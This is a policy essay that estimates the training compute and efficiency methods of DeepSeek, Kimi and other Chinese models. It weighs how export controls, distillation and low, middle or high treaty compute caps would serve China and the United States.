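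By the usual formula, the training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is consistent with the reported chip time. Pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million H800-hours, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. Each chip would therefore have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, which is 35% of the H800's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic and a normal rate for a large training run. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), gives 39% because it also counts attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. The formula leaves this step out, and including it brings the total to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

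So DeepSeek's figures for the size of the model, the amount of data and the chip time are consistent with each other. The check can't rule out that the company omitted something, because it relies on the company's own figures, but a large understatement of the chip time would have implied that the chips ran impossibly fast.

### Where the savings came from

Most of the saving in FLOP comes from a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. V3 instead divides most of its parameters into small networks called experts, with 256 in a typical layer. For each token, the model scores all 256, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and adds their outputs, weighted by score. One further expert processes every token. V3 therefore stores 671 billion parameters but does only as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with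 37 billion. Zhao and colleagues put the computation needed for training at 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters.

This only works well if the experts share the load. If many tokens go to the same few experts, the chips holding those experts become a bottleneck and the other chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads during training, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mostly avoided this problem by adding an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

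Latent attention saves memory. As a model writes, it stores data called keys and values for each earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In a long conversation, this data can fill much of a chip's memory. V3 stores a compressed version that takes up 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52. This helps mostly in inference, and it reduces the need for high-bandwidth memory, which China finds hard to make.

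DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles a chip's speed, and 8-bit numbers take up half the space. But 8 bits can represent only a narrow range of values. The standard method scales a whole table of numbers so that the largest one fits, but a single very large number can then cause many small ones to be rounded to zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an outlier could affect only its own group. The H800 also loses accuracy when it adds up long lists of 8-bit products, so DeepSeek's software moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 items. The most sensitive steps, including attention, stayed in higher precision. In trial runs, the model's training error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

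The last group of techniques dealt with the H800's weak point, the links between chips in the same server, which Nvidia had slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Mixture of experts needs a lot of communication because a token's eight experts may be on chips in eight different servers. Without these techniques, V3's chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as computing.

DeepSeek reduced the traffic by restricting each token to experts on at most four servers. The system sends one copy of the token's data to each server over the slow network, then passes it between that server's chips over faster links. DeepSeek also arranged the work so that a chip computes on one batch of tokens while the data for another batch is being transferred. However, up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip had to handle communication instead of computation.

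Most of these techniques help more against chip controls than against a compute threshold. Chip controls limit the number and quality of chips, so any technique that gets more work out of each chip helps. A compute threshold counts operations. Unless the rule says otherwise, an 8-bit operation counts as one FLOP, just like a 16-bit one, and a chip that spends less time waiting for data reaches the threshold sooner. Of the four techniques, only mixture of experts does much to fit a better model under a threshold. Some of DeepSeek's cleverest engineering was a response to the H800's limits and would not help with this.

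### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek calculated its well-known cost figure of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million H800-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Besides pre-training, those hours include 119,000 to extend the length of text the model can handle and 5,000 for post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

DeepSeek said the figure excludes its earlier research and trial runs, which can use a lot of compute. To test 8-bit training, it trained models of two sizes on about a trillion tokens each and compared the results with 16-bit training. The larger model resembled DeepSeek's previous model, V2, which needs 155 billion FLOP per token. Training it once in each format would take about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8% of V3's final run, for one test of one technique.

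The figure also leaves out salaries, the cost of serving users, and the training of DeepSeek's R1 models. V3 learned some of its reasoning from those models, which is probably one reason its post-training took so few hours.

Someone who already knew exactly what to do could have rented the chips and repeated the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 for roughly $5.6 million, but that figure is a poor estimate of what V3 cost to develop.

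### How much compute do the newer models use?

Chinese developers have published enough about several later models to repeat the calculation. The figures in the table come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025), and two other DeepSeek reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). They cover only pre-training and leave out attention.

| Model | Date | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
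|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

(The last row assumes that training uses all 16 billion of the parameters that V4.1-Flash activates when it writes. It activates only 8 billion when it reads a prompt.)

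Alibaba's Qwen3, from April 2025, falls in the same range. Its largest version has 22 billion active parameters and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is considerably bigger. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Training a model of that size on 16 trillion tokens takes more than 10^25 FLOP, and K2 was trained on nearly that many tokens. If K3 was trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro, it used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

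DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute is just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP if attention is not counted. Attention added about 12% to V3's total, and a similar addition would put V4-Pro above the threshold, even without counting reinforcement learning.

Even V4-Pro's total is only about 4% of what the Horinger campus could perform in 90 days. DeepSeek's engineers acknowledged the controls' effect on V3. They designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips but deployed only slightly more than 2,000 because of what Zhao and colleagues call "policy and regulatory constraints".

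### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The estimate uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months for reasoning tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed.

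Part of this disagreement comes from converting scores into months. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights, a group that Chinese developers lead, have been four months and 8 index points behind the best closed models. But on Epoch AI's trend the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so an 8-point gap should take about seven months to close. Both numbers can be right because the frontier jumps when a company releases a new model, and the difference between four and seven months doesn't mean very much.

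The lag also depends heavily on the task. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes Kimi K3, for example, as very near the frontier when it came out. On one test of office work done by AI agents, only Claude Fable 5 beat it. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), called it probably the most capable Chinese model.

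Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest models with strong cyber skills, according to a joint British and American government evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives its overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

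DeepSeek reports a similar pattern for V4.1-Flash, which it considers level with the best closed models on standard agent benchmarks but behind on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. Similarly, the smaller version of V4 came close to V4-Pro in reasoning when given more reasoning time, but remained behind in knowledge. Efficient training seems to close the gap more in everyday coding and reasoning than in specialised knowledge. If so, general benchmarks may understate the American lead in the areas that worry governments most, such as cyberattacks.

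### Does efficiency defeat the chip controls?

A rough way to combine chips and methods is to multiply them:

effective compute = training compute × training efficiency

Efficient training narrows the compute gap only while the lab with fewer chips has methods that the other lacks. If an American lab trains with ten times as much compute as a Chinese one, and the Chinese lab finds a method that doubles its efficiency, the gap in effective compute falls from tenfold to fivefold. It returns to tenfold once the American lab adopts the same method.

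Chinese labs don't keep an advantage in training efficiency for long, because they publish their methods in great detail. Moonshot's K3, for example, uses DeepSeek's latent attention and an improved version of its method for balancing experts, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. American labs can read the same reports but publish much less about their own best models, so the exchange of ideas probably favours the US, which already has more chips.

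A serious counterargument is that scarcity makes labs inventive. "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum, adding that this forced the company to concentrate on fundamental research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026). The progress on memory fits this argument well. V4.1-Flash needs only 890 bytes of fast memory per token for its main store of earlier text, about one-eightieth of what V3 needed.

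Moonshot didn't use its efficiency gains to get by with fewer chips, which makes sense because a lab that gets more out of each chip has more reason to want additional ones. In its K3 report, Moonshot argues that developers of open models have neglected pre-training and will fall further behind closed models unless they scale it up. K3 activates more than twice as many parameters for each token as V4-Pro.

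Research also requires chips, so a lab with few can test fewer ideas, and not many at full scale. DeepSeek tried each of V3's techniques on small models first, tuned them a little at large scale, and then combined them all in a single final run. That was disciplined, but a lab with ten times the chips could have tried many more combinations and tolerated some failures. In the long run, the controls may slow the discovery of efficient methods as well as their use.

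Serving users also takes computing power. After K3's launch, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it didn't have enough. It also charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so K3 wasn't cheap like DeepSeek's R1. A shortage of chips would explain the high price, though a company with a popular model might charge that much anyway.

The same model can generate text much faster on better hardware. Zhao and colleagues calculated that communication between chips limits V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user on their type of network. On Nvidia's GB200 system, which links 72 chips directly, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200. Slower generation affects training as well as customers, because it also slows reinforcement learning.

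Whether efficiency gains defeat the controls depends on what the controls are for. If they are meant to preserve an American lead, gains that both countries share leave most of it in place. But efficiency will eventually defeat controls meant to keep a particular capability, such as automating serious cyberattacks, out of China's reach. If efficiency rises by a factor of 2.5 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a tenth in about two and a half years. A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute could then reach that capability without more chips, so the controls would have delayed it by about two and a half years.

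The measured lag is much shorter than that, partly because Chinese labs have been adding chips all along. American companies say copying is another reason.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). This saves compute because the student doesn't have to learn everything by trial and error. A model learning mathematics by reinforcement learning wastes most of its early attempts, whereas a student can learn from thousands of worked solutions from the start.

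The technique itself is not improper. Moonshot built nine specialised teacher models for K3 and combined their skills in a single model. American developers also learn from Chinese models. Fortune reports that the lab Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to produce some of the early post-training data for one of its models.

The dispute is about distilling models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to the law and policy forum Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

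The Chinese government denies that Chinese companies do this. The three labs had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported on Anthropic's accusations. Outsiders can't easily verify the accusations, because the evidence is mainly account records that the American companies hold, and these companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. Still, Anthropic's figures are specific, and OpenAI made a similar complaint.

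Just Security concludes that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. That seems plausible, but distillation probably contributed little to the low training compute. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, they would total 16 to 160 billion tokens, split among three labs. Even the whole amount is less than 0.5% of the training data for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That is too little to replace pre-training, and the savings from mixture of experts and 8-bit arithmetic have nothing to do with distillation. It could make a big difference in post-training, where a modest number of high-quality examples can teach a model to reason or use tools. Distillation may therefore partly explain why the lag on benchmarks is short, but engineering explains most of the reduction in training compute.

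Distillation may also explain why the lag is longest in hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a reason for K3's poor results there. Perhaps this is because American models often refuse to help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on their answers would see few examples of this skill. That is only a guess, and K3's developers may just have given hacking less attention.

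A lab that depends on distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, and American companies can make this harder by closing accounts or hiding their models' reasoning. Distillation also helps a lab less as it catches up with the strongest models.

Distillation creates a gap in a compute threshold because a student model's training total doesn't normally include the compute used to train its teacher. If a regulator licensed a few companies to train models above the threshold, other developers could use the outputs of those models to improve their own while staying below it.

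### What a fixed threshold permits over time

Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency are rough. Moonshot AI claims that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its compute as K2, which came out a year earlier. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024, from older models, that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. DeepSeek's latest models suggest a faster rate. V4.1-Flash came five months after V4-Pro, and DeepSeek found their base models comparable, though V4.1-Flash's used less than half the training compute. At that pace, the gain would be about seven times a year. But this estimate is based on a single pair of models, which DeepSeek tested itself, and better training data accounts for part of the improvement.

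As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold allows more capable models. If a cap of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, counting pre-training only, had applied throughout 2026, it would have prohibited DeepSeek-V4-Pro (9.7 × 10^24) in April but allowed V4.1-Flash (4.3 × 10^24), which has a base model about as good, in September.

Gains in training efficiency have a large effect over several years. The next table assumes a cap of 10^25 FLOP and an efficiency gain of 2.5 times a year. The middle column shows how much compute a developer would need with today's methods to match the best model the cap allows. The last column shows how low the cap would have to go to hold capability at today's level.

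| Years from now | Today's equivalent of a 10^25 FLOP run | Cap needed to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2 | 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP |

Training efficiency might improve at a different rate under a cap. Developers who couldn't train larger models would put more effort into better methods, but they couldn't find out which methods work best in very large runs. A limit on training also wouldn't stop developers from running a finished model for longer on each problem, as DeepSeek did with the smaller version of V4. That takes inference compute, so it helps a country with plenty of chips more than one with few.

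An agreement could lower its threshold on a schedule, but the negotiators would have to guess the rate of progress in advance. If they assumed that training efficiency would improve 2.5-fold a year and it actually improved sevenfold, the permitted capability would still rise quickly. A threshold also becomes harder to enforce as it falls. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 H100-equivalents, which is a substantial data centre. After three years on the schedule in the table, inspectors would have to look for runs of 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which take only about 200 H100-equivalents over the same period.

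## Would a low, middle or high threshold serve China best?

The best threshold for China depends mainly on the largest training run it could make without an agreement. A cap far below that size would stop Chinese developers as well as American ones. A cap at about that size would hold back only the Americans, and one far above it would leave their lead unchanged. By this reasoning, a middle threshold suits China best, but the United States has little reason to offer one. The reasoning leaves out several factors, such as fear of accidents and the growth of China's chip industry, that could lead China to prefer a lower or higher threshold.

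Published proposals cover a wide range. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare proposed caps from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

### Three numbers

Let C be the compute used in the largest training run China can carry out, U the same for the United States, and T the cap. If both countries obey the cap, China's largest run uses the smaller of C and T, and the largest American run uses the smaller of U and T. The American lead in training compute is the American amount divided by the Chinese one.

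In this illustrative example, C is 10^26 FLOP and U is 10^27 FLOP. The largest known clusters could do about three times as much in 90 days, but the tenfold gap between the two countries is realistic.

| Cap (T) | China's largest run | US largest run | China gives up | US gives up | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10^26 | 10^27 | – | – | 10 |
| 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 99% | 99.9% | 1 |
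| 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | nothing | 90% | 1 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | nothing | 70% | 3 |
| 10^28 | 10^26 | 10^27 | nothing | nothing | 10 |

If China wants to train the largest models it can and keep the American lead small, its best cap is 10^26 FLOP, which equals C, the largest training run it can make. A lower cap would restrict China's own training without reducing the American lead, which is already down to 1, or parity, with a cap at C. A higher cap would let the United States pull ahead with runs that China can't match. The best cap is the same however China weighs the two aims, because no other cap does better on either.

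If the United States has the same two aims, it should refuse every binding cap in the table. At 3 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have to cut its largest run by 70%, and its lead would fall from 10 times China's largest run to 3 times. It would get nothing in return, because China wasn't going to train anything that large. So an American government that signs a binding cap must want something else, such as safety or a concession on another issue.

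Now suppose the United States lifts the chip controls, and Chinese companies buy enough chips to raise C to 5 × 10^26 FLOP while U stays the same.

| Cap (T) | China's largest run | US largest run | China gives up | US gives up | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 5 × 10^26 | 10^27 | – | – | 2 |
| 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 1 |
| 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 80% | 90% | 1 |
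| 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 40% | 70% | 1 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | nothing | 50% | 1 |
| 10^28 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^27 | nothing | nothing | 2 |

China's best cap rises with C, to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A cap of 10^26 FLOP, which previously did not limit China's runs, would now cut its largest run by 80%. China would also gain less from any cap, because even the best one would close only a twofold gap. The chip controls therefore lower the cap China would choose, but they also mean it would gain more from having one.

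This makes timing a problem for Chinese negotiators. If they accepted 10^26 FLOP while the controls were in force and Washington later lifted the controls, a threshold that had not constrained Chinese developers could become a serious constraint. This is plausible, since Washington reversed itself on the H20 within three months.

American negotiators would have the opposite worry, that China would secretly break the agreement and catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. A follower that secretly carries on catches up with the paused leader in 12 months, or in 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Deterring the follower with equal compute also takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan's numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that more chips for China would make a cap harder to police as well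 as less attractive to China.

### A low cap: the MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, has drafted a detailed treaty with a low compute cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty's articles for a coalition led by the United States and China.

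The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval in advance, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The draft also bans further training of any existing model beyond 10^23 FLOP, to stop developers from building up old models instead.

Nobody knows how much training compute produces a dangerous model, so MIRI's researchers chose 10^24 FLOP to stay below the level at which they expect danger, with a margin for better algorithms. They set the lower threshold at 10^22 FLOP partly for convenience. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach it, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless.

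A cap of 10^24 FLOP is low even by Chinese standards. Scher and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, is above it. So is every Chinese model whose training compute was calculated in the previous section, including DeepSeek-V3 from 2024. Their developers could keep running these models but couldn't train new ones on the same scale. But China's chip shortage would hardly matter for training, since many Chinese companies have far more chips than a 10^24 FLOP run needs.

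A low cap would mostly freeze the American lead in AI for several years. MIRI's researchers list among the drawbacks of their draft agreement that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", which is only partly true, though it is the best argument for China to sign. The cap would equalise new training runs, but existing models would stay in use, and the best of those belong to American companies that keep them private. If training efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year, it would be about five years before a run of 10^24 FLOP could match what 10^26 FLOP achieves today. The draft would lengthen that wait by restricting research into more efficient training. A low cap could still be a good deal for China if the American lead would otherwise keep growing.

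The draft's rules on chips would also favour whoever is ahead when it takes effect. They restrict research into better AI chips and better ways of making them, which could keep Huawei and its foundry, SMIC, behind Nvidia and TSMC. Sales of AI chips between member countries would have a presumption of approval, so China could probably buy chips that the United States now withholds. But both countries would have to consent to sales of chipmaking tools, so the United States could block them and keep China dependent on imported chips for as long as the treaty lasted.

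How much China would lose from a low cap depends on what its government wants AI for. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in fields such as manufacturing, healthcare and government services, and aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence. Existing models can do much of this work. A low cap would still deprive China of better future models, and it would badly hurt DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which compete by training new ones.

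### A middle cap: binding only the United States

A cap near C would spare those companies, at least at first. Chinese developers could carry on as before, while American ones would have to scale back. Even a cap at three times C would cut the American lead from tenfold to threefold.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reasons similarly in Plan A, its July 2026 proposal for a joint US-Chinese regime. Plan A caps the capability of AI models, and both countries raise the cap at the same rate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the group expects China to agree partly because it is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor".

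A tie is unattractive to the United States for the same reason it attracts China. President Trump has said that the United States is leading China and everyone else in AI and "will continue to do so", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Anthropic, which would have to obey the cap, has argued for keeping the American lead in compute and credits the export controls with protecting it. A cap near C would require Washington to give up by treaty the lead it has spent four years defending with those controls.

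It might take extreme pressure to change this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which an American company builds an AI system that can do almost all remote work. China fears that the United States will use it to develop something far more powerful, and threatens war. To avoid a conflict that could become nuclear, the two countries sign a "mostly one-directional agreement" to slow American development, which is the kind of cap that would suit China best. Inspectors monitor mainly the United States, because China has so little compute.

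A more peaceful possibility is that American officials come to believe training runs above 10^26 FLOP are dangerous no matter who conducts them. They would then have their own reason to stop such runs.

### A high cap: room to grow

A cap of 10^28 FLOP would constrain nobody at first. China would keep all its room to catch up, and inspectors would have few sites to visit. But the United States would keep its tenfold lead, so China would probably gain little beyond some diplomatic credit.

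This changes once C and U grow. Suppose C doubles and U triples every year, in line with forecasts of a widening gap. The next table compares no cap with a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the largest run the United States can make at the start.

| Years from now | C | U | American lead without a cap | American lead with a cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^27 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^27 | 15 | 5 |
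| 2 | 4 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^27 | 23 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 34 | 1.25 |

This cap restricts neither country when they sign it. Three years later it has almost closed the gap, and China still hasn't had to give up any runs. Expected growth in Chinese chips therefore raises China's preferred cap towards the size of run it expects to be able to make in a few years. Such a cap might also be easier to negotiate than one near today's C, because no American company would have to scale back at once. But American officials can make the same calculation and would see that their developers would hit the cap within months.

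A cap on training doesn't stop either country from accumulating chips. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites Plan A's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that its deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the cap in the table collapsed after three years, the American lead could jump from 1.25 to 34 once companies finished new training runs. China would therefore have reason to want limits on chip stocks too, or to keep building up its own.

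A Chinese government that expects to catch up might not want a cap at all. Some observers call China's strategy "fast follow", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. On this account, China expects to need ten years to match American chip production. Until then, it accepts that its models will lag by one or two years and relies on its strength in applying them. If that is the plan, a low or middle cap could lock in restrictions just as China's own chips become good enough for larger training runs.

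*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, also doubts that China sees itself as losing. It cites China's lead in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else, and argues that a confident, rising country is unlikely to accept an extremely invasive treaty over an eight-month lag in AI. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. The model implies the same, because it works the same way whichever country is ahead. If C grew larger than U, the best cap for the United States would be U.

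### Better methods and borrowed ones

Rising training efficiency makes a low cap less restrictive. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At the 3-fold rate, in about four years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match what a run of 10^26 FLOP achieves today. At the 60-fold rate, it would do so in little more than one year. Rising efficiency therefore lowers China's preferred cap somewhat, if an agreement leaves research unrestricted.

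If labs competed on methods, Chinese labs might not gain an advantage, because American labs could use their extra chips to test ten times as many ideas in runs below the cap.

Regulators could also remove the benefit. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the threshold, using tests of what models can do with a given amount of compute. If the panel lowered the cap whenever methods improved, a low cap would stay as restrictive as it was at the start.

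Reliance on American models gives China a reason to prefer a higher cap. In Gan's model, the follower progresses through its own research and by picking up knowledge from the leader. The further behind it is, the more it can pick up, and this alone closes about 10.6% of the gap each month. At the start, it provides 81% of the follower's progress. Gan derived this share by assuming that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, not by measuring it.

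If the share is anywhere near that high, a cap that binds only the United States would slow China too. Chinese developers would soon have little left to copy and would have to make the rest of the progress themselves. Distillation is only one way knowledge spreads; published research is another. But Anthropic puts great weight on distillation, saying that Chinese labs have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in the controls and large-scale distillation.

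How much this matters depends again on what China wants. If it wants good models at low cost, it benefits from letting American companies pay for enormous training runs and then learning from the results, but copying isn't enough if it wants to catch up.

### Chips that a training cap leaves free

A training cap doesn't limit inference compute, where the United States also has about a tenfold advantage. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run the finished model. So the country with more chips can run many more copies of the same model.

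Suppose a cap has made the best new American and Chinese models equally good, and running one copy takes eight H100-equivalents. The roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in China could run 375,000 copies, and 30 million in the United States could run 3.75 million. If the copies write software or do scientific research, the United States gets ten times as much work from its copies as China does. If they do AI research, their discoveries could also reopen the gap between the models.

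This makes every cap less valuable to China, especially a low one. Under a very low cap, both countries would move nearly all of their training chips to inference, and the United States has far more of these chips. China would give up its own large training runs in exchange for equality in training, but who benefited from AI would depend on inference.

China would then have good reason to ask for chips as well as a cap, because a cap on training can't reduce the American advantage in inference. The January 2026 rule could allow sales of as many as 2 million H200s to China, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Two million more H100-equivalents would cut the American inference advantage from about tenfold to about sixfold.

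A limit on inference, the obvious alternative, would be much harder to enforce. Barnett argues that it would require monitoring even small clusters and checking what each one is doing. The MIRI draft leaves existing models free to run. Its authors judged in 2025 that these models weren't capable enough to greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence, and they warn that monitoring would get harder the longer AI advanced before an agreement.

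### Fear of accidents

Fear of what AI might do would give China a reason of its own to want a cap below C, which it has so far lacked. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an arms race could end with humanity losing control of AI. China would suffer from such a disaster whether it began in an American data centre or a Chinese one.

If training runs become unacceptably dangerous at size D, China's best cap is the lower of C and D. Suppose the United States also fears such runs enough to give up its lead. If D is 10^25 FLOP, which is below what either country can do, both want the same cap. If D is 3 × 10^26, the United States wants the cap set there, but China still prefers C, which is 10^26, so they have something to bargain over. A low cap therefore looks realistic only if both governments believe that even fairly small runs are dangerous. Scher and colleagues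 concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

Gan's example shows how much the fear matters. Each country scores 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. Of the gain of 1.5, 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from savings on development. Each country's monitoring costs come out of this gain. To deter cheating at the start of the pause, the monitoring must be good enough to discover a secret programme after about 31 months on average, which gives roughly a one-in-three chance of discovery before the follower has caught up. The gain is large enough to cover the cost of monitoring that discovers a programme in 18 months, so an agreement is possible.

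If the same formulas leave out the risk of catastrophe, racing becomes less frightening and cheating more tempting, so monitoring would have to discover a secret programme in about 10 months. But the gain falls to 0.6, which is only enough to justify monitoring that would take about 45 months to discover one. The scores are invented, so the exact figures mean little, but they illustrate why the savings from not racing may be too small to sustain an agreement.

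### The price of inspection

A low cap needs far more intrusive inspection than a high one. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for detecting sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and less reliable for smaller ones. On that estimate, satellites could find the 32,000 H100-equivalents needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, but the 320 needed for a 10^24 run of the same length would fit into an ordinary building.

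The MIRI draft therefore requires much more than satellite monitoring. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and give inspectors continuous access. If inspectors couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Each country would also have to hand over a register of its chips, with serial numbers where available. The register would be awkward for China because it would show the United States hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips and perhaps help trace the sellers.

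*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites an argument by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman that arms control often fails because inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets, and the inspected country may then prefer an arms race. Barnett expects that some governments won't want to open military data centres. MIRI's draft tries to address this by allowing more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites, though a rival might not trust a site that it can't properly inspect.

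All this gives a secretive government a reason to prefer a high cap. But China would also get to inspect the United States. Under the draft, anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP has to disclose the training code and give the treaty's staff supervised access to the data. Information about the run then goes to both governments. The country with the better methods has more to lose from this, and for now that is probably the United States. If the Chinese government cared more about learning what American labs were doing than about guarding its own secrets, it might even welcome inspection.

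### Who grants the licence?

It is hard to judge a licensing threshold's effect from its height without knowing who approves the runs above it. Suppose every run above 10^25 FLOP needs a licence, with C and U still at 10^26 and 10^27.

| Who decides | China's largest run | US largest run | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each government licenses its own developers and approves everything | 10^26 | 10^27 | 10 |
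| Both governments must approve each run, and they never agree | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| A US-led body approves American runs and refuses Chinese ones | 10^25 | 10^27 | 100 |

If each government licenses its own developers, China can accept almost any threshold, because it would give up only what it chose to. It wouldn't gain much either, since Washington could approve every American run.

Joint approval is much more attractive to China. Under the MIRI draft, a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP can start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes. The developer may use only techniques from an approved list, and each government can veto decisions of the treaty's technical body.

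Joint approval at this threshold would give China a veto over American training runs, which it can't get any other way, but it would also give the US a veto over nearly all serious Chinese training. China would do much better if joint approval were required only above 10^26 FLOP. Chinese developers wouldn't need permission, while American ones would need Beijing's consent for every run that extended their lead. China would also prefer this to a cap at the same level, because it could demand something in return for its consent. The advantage would fade as C grew and Chinese developers began to need American approval too.

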